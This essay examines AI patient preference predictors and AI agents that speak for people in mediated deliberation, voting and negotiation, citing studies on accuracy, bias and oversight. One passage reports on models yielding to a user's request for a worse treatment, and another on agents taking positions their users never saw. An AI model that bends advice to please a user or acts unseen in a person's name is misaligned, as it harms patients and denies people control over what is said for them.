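In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*, a statistical model that would estimate a patient's wishes from surveys of people with similar characteristics. Critics objected that these predictions would rest on facts about other people. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends a personalised version that would fine-tune a language model on the patient's own writing and other records.

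*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine, 2025) tested three models that predict whether a person would want resuscitation. The models use conventional machine learning instead of a language model and draw on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. One uses demographic facts, another uses data that health records are likely to contain, and the third uses richer personal information. All three were more accurate than the people's own partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

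At that rate, the predictor would be wrong about 294 patients in every 1,000, compared with 320 for relatives who were right 68% of the time. Accuracy also treats resuscitating a patient against his wishes and wrongly leaving him to die as equal errors. Only the first leaves him a chance that he may recover enough to refuse further treatment. Some patients would still consider the first error worse, so the predictor would also need to predict which error each patient considers worse.

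NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* gives 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype of the personalised version, which learns a person's priorities by taking them through a series of scenarios. This is higher than the 70.6%, but the figures aren't comparable because the prototype's users were able to answer questions about themselves, which the man after his stroke can't do. NUS Medicine now presents the system as a "patient co-pilot" that helps people weigh their own values, so it has moved from deciding for people towards helping them decide.

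### Objections to predicting a patient's wishes

Nobody can confirm a prediction with the patient who needs it. If he dies, he can't be asked, and if he recovers, the illness may have changed what he wants. Earp and colleagues accept this but point out that it applies equally to a relative's judgement. They recommend testing predictors and relatives on people who can still answer, including some who are close to losing that ability. Such tests are fair to both, but patients' wishes can change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, so a system that had learned a patient's old wishes perfectly could still be wrong about his latest ones.

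Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if the man's messages and records show what he wanted, his family and doctors can read them directly, with more context than a model would keep. If they don't, the model will produce a plausible answer that at best reflects what similar people want. This argument is strongest when the records either make his wishes clear or contain nothing about them. Many patients will have left scattered hints, such as a remark about a parent's last months in hospital, and a model might combine more of these than a family could. Even then, a tool that found the remarks and showed them to the man's wife would let her judge what they meant.

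Other critics think that predicting someone's choice accurately is not enough to respect their autonomy, because the model would not understand the person's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on what "understanding" requires, and that not every preference comes from reasoning. The objection matters more in practice when a model's answer changes with the wording of the question. A hospital would be unlikely to rely on a wife whose decision to continue or stop treatment depended on how the doctor phrased the question. Earp and colleagues agree that developers would have to test for this.

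Critics also worry about privacy, social media posts that give a false picture of someone, and damage to family relationships. A prediction could relieve the man's wife of some of the burden, or the hospital could use it to overrule her. Most patients seem to care more about an accurate prediction than about sparing their relatives stress. This supports following a predictor over the family's objections only if it is clearly more accurate than the family, and the present margin is small.

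The user may also influence the model's answer. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) studies models that advise either a patient or the patient's adult child. In some versions of each case, the user asks for the worse of two treatments, citing practical limits, moral beliefs or distress. A predictor needs the same kind of test, one that changes the relative's wishes but keeps the patient's records the same. If the prediction changes, it partly represents the relative.

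### Votes, bargains and mediated statements

Once each person has an agent, the group still needs a way to combine the agents' positions. One way is a mediated discussion, in which a person or a model drafts a statement that the group might share. The best-known experiment is Google DeepMind's 2024 "Habermas Machine", the source of Jarrett and colleagues' data. One language model wrote candidate statements from people's opinions, and a second predicted how strongly each person would endorse them. People then criticised the leading statement, and the system revised it.

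*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a sample of 5,734 UK residents. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time. Groups also ended up less divided than they began. The preference for the machine's statements is modest, and the main advantage may be that a model can serve many groups at once. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that the first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones tended to give minorities too much weight.

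Whether this is a fault depends on what the statement is for. A minority with a serious objection might deserve more than its share of the text, but a summary of public opinion should not overstate the minority's view. Some critics also reject agreement as the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their own positions. Volpe also argues that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, did not make consensus the goal of discussion.

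The people in that experiment still wrote their own opinions and critiques. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe a public website where agents do this for their users. An agent interviews its user, stores a summary of her views and joins discussions while she is away. Agents can propose statements, and they rank all the proposals. The site picks a winner by the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs and chooses the one that beats every other. If no statement does, it compares chains of these pairwise wins to choose one.

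A vote of this kind requires only a ranking from each agent, but the agent may have ranked few of the statements itself. When someone adds a statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until that agent is next active. Until then, the agent's vote can include a statement that neither it nor its user has considered.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement. No method was best at both reflecting the agents' views and giving a policymaker something definite to act on. Agents may also accept vague text too readily. When Anthis and colleagues let agents draft policies in ordinary language, every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The researchers then had the agents divide a fixed budget instead, where more money for one priority meant less for another.

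Bargaining suits cases where two sides can trade, but it requires the agent to keep secrets. *Loyal Agents* (2026) gives the example of a seller who asks a buyer's agent how flexible the buyer is on price. A candid answer helps the seller frame an offer but weakens the buyer's position. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) therefore judges agents by whether they advance their users' economic interests, not by whether they bargain like people. Suppose a part costs the seller $60 to make and is worth $100 to the buyer. A buyer's agent that pays $95 gives the seller $35 of the $40 gain, while one that fails to reach a deal loses the whole gain for both sides. A test of how closely the agent imitated its user's style would not detect either failure.

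Anthis and colleagues asked 746 people to try three of these arrangements for dividing a budget. Each person spoke for herself in a discussion with four agents, sent an agent to speak for her, and gave her views to a single AI that wrote the policy. Most people preferred speaking for themselves. Sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The other members of each discussion were simulated, so nobody lost to a real person, which is when people may care most about how well their agent argued.

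### People left out, corrections and permission

On Habermolt, opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users were more alike than those they wrote after an interview on the topic. Their average similarity was 0.745, against 0.649 after interviews (1 means the same direction of meaning). In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written without consultation began with the same phrase. Agents with longer user profiles did not write more distinctive opinions. The difference fits Chen and colleagues' assumption that an agent falls back on the model's general guess when it has too little information, but its size is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews.

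This is worst for people whose views are far from that guess and who leave few records. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* notes that medical records often under-document the preferences of marginalised patients. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are also less likely than white patients to have an order against resuscitation, partly because of historical mistrust of medicine. A predictor could learn this pattern and apply it to a patient who doesn't share the mistrust. Other people may go unrepresented because they don't take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports that some groups are much less willing to join a discussion when AI mediates it.

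Habermolt's users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has produced, and the site then recalculates the result. A weekly email shows each user the action that a model judges most likely to have misrepresented her. The model compares the agent's actions with its stored summary of her views, so if the summary is wrong, the email may miss the resulting mistakes. People who help build their agent may still not check it. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), a study in which people helped write their own agent's description, warns in its subtitle that "participation may drive overtrust". Its researchers planned to give users and agents the same survey questions, which would show a user where her agent was wrong before it acted for her.

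A Habermolt user decides how often her agent may join new discussions, and the agent chooses which ones. She has authorised it to take part in general, but she may not know about most of the positions it takes in her name. This general authorisation may be enough when the result only informs a debate, but she has a stronger claim to approve the agent's position first when the result decides how to spend public money.

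After his stroke, the man can neither correct a predictor nor consent to its use. His wife could do both, but she would then be adjusting the evidence meant to check her own judgement. Earp and colleagues discuss a proposal that avoids this problem. While the man is still well, the predictor drafts his advance instructions, and he edits and approves the draft. The clinic could offer him the draft when he comes in about his tablets.
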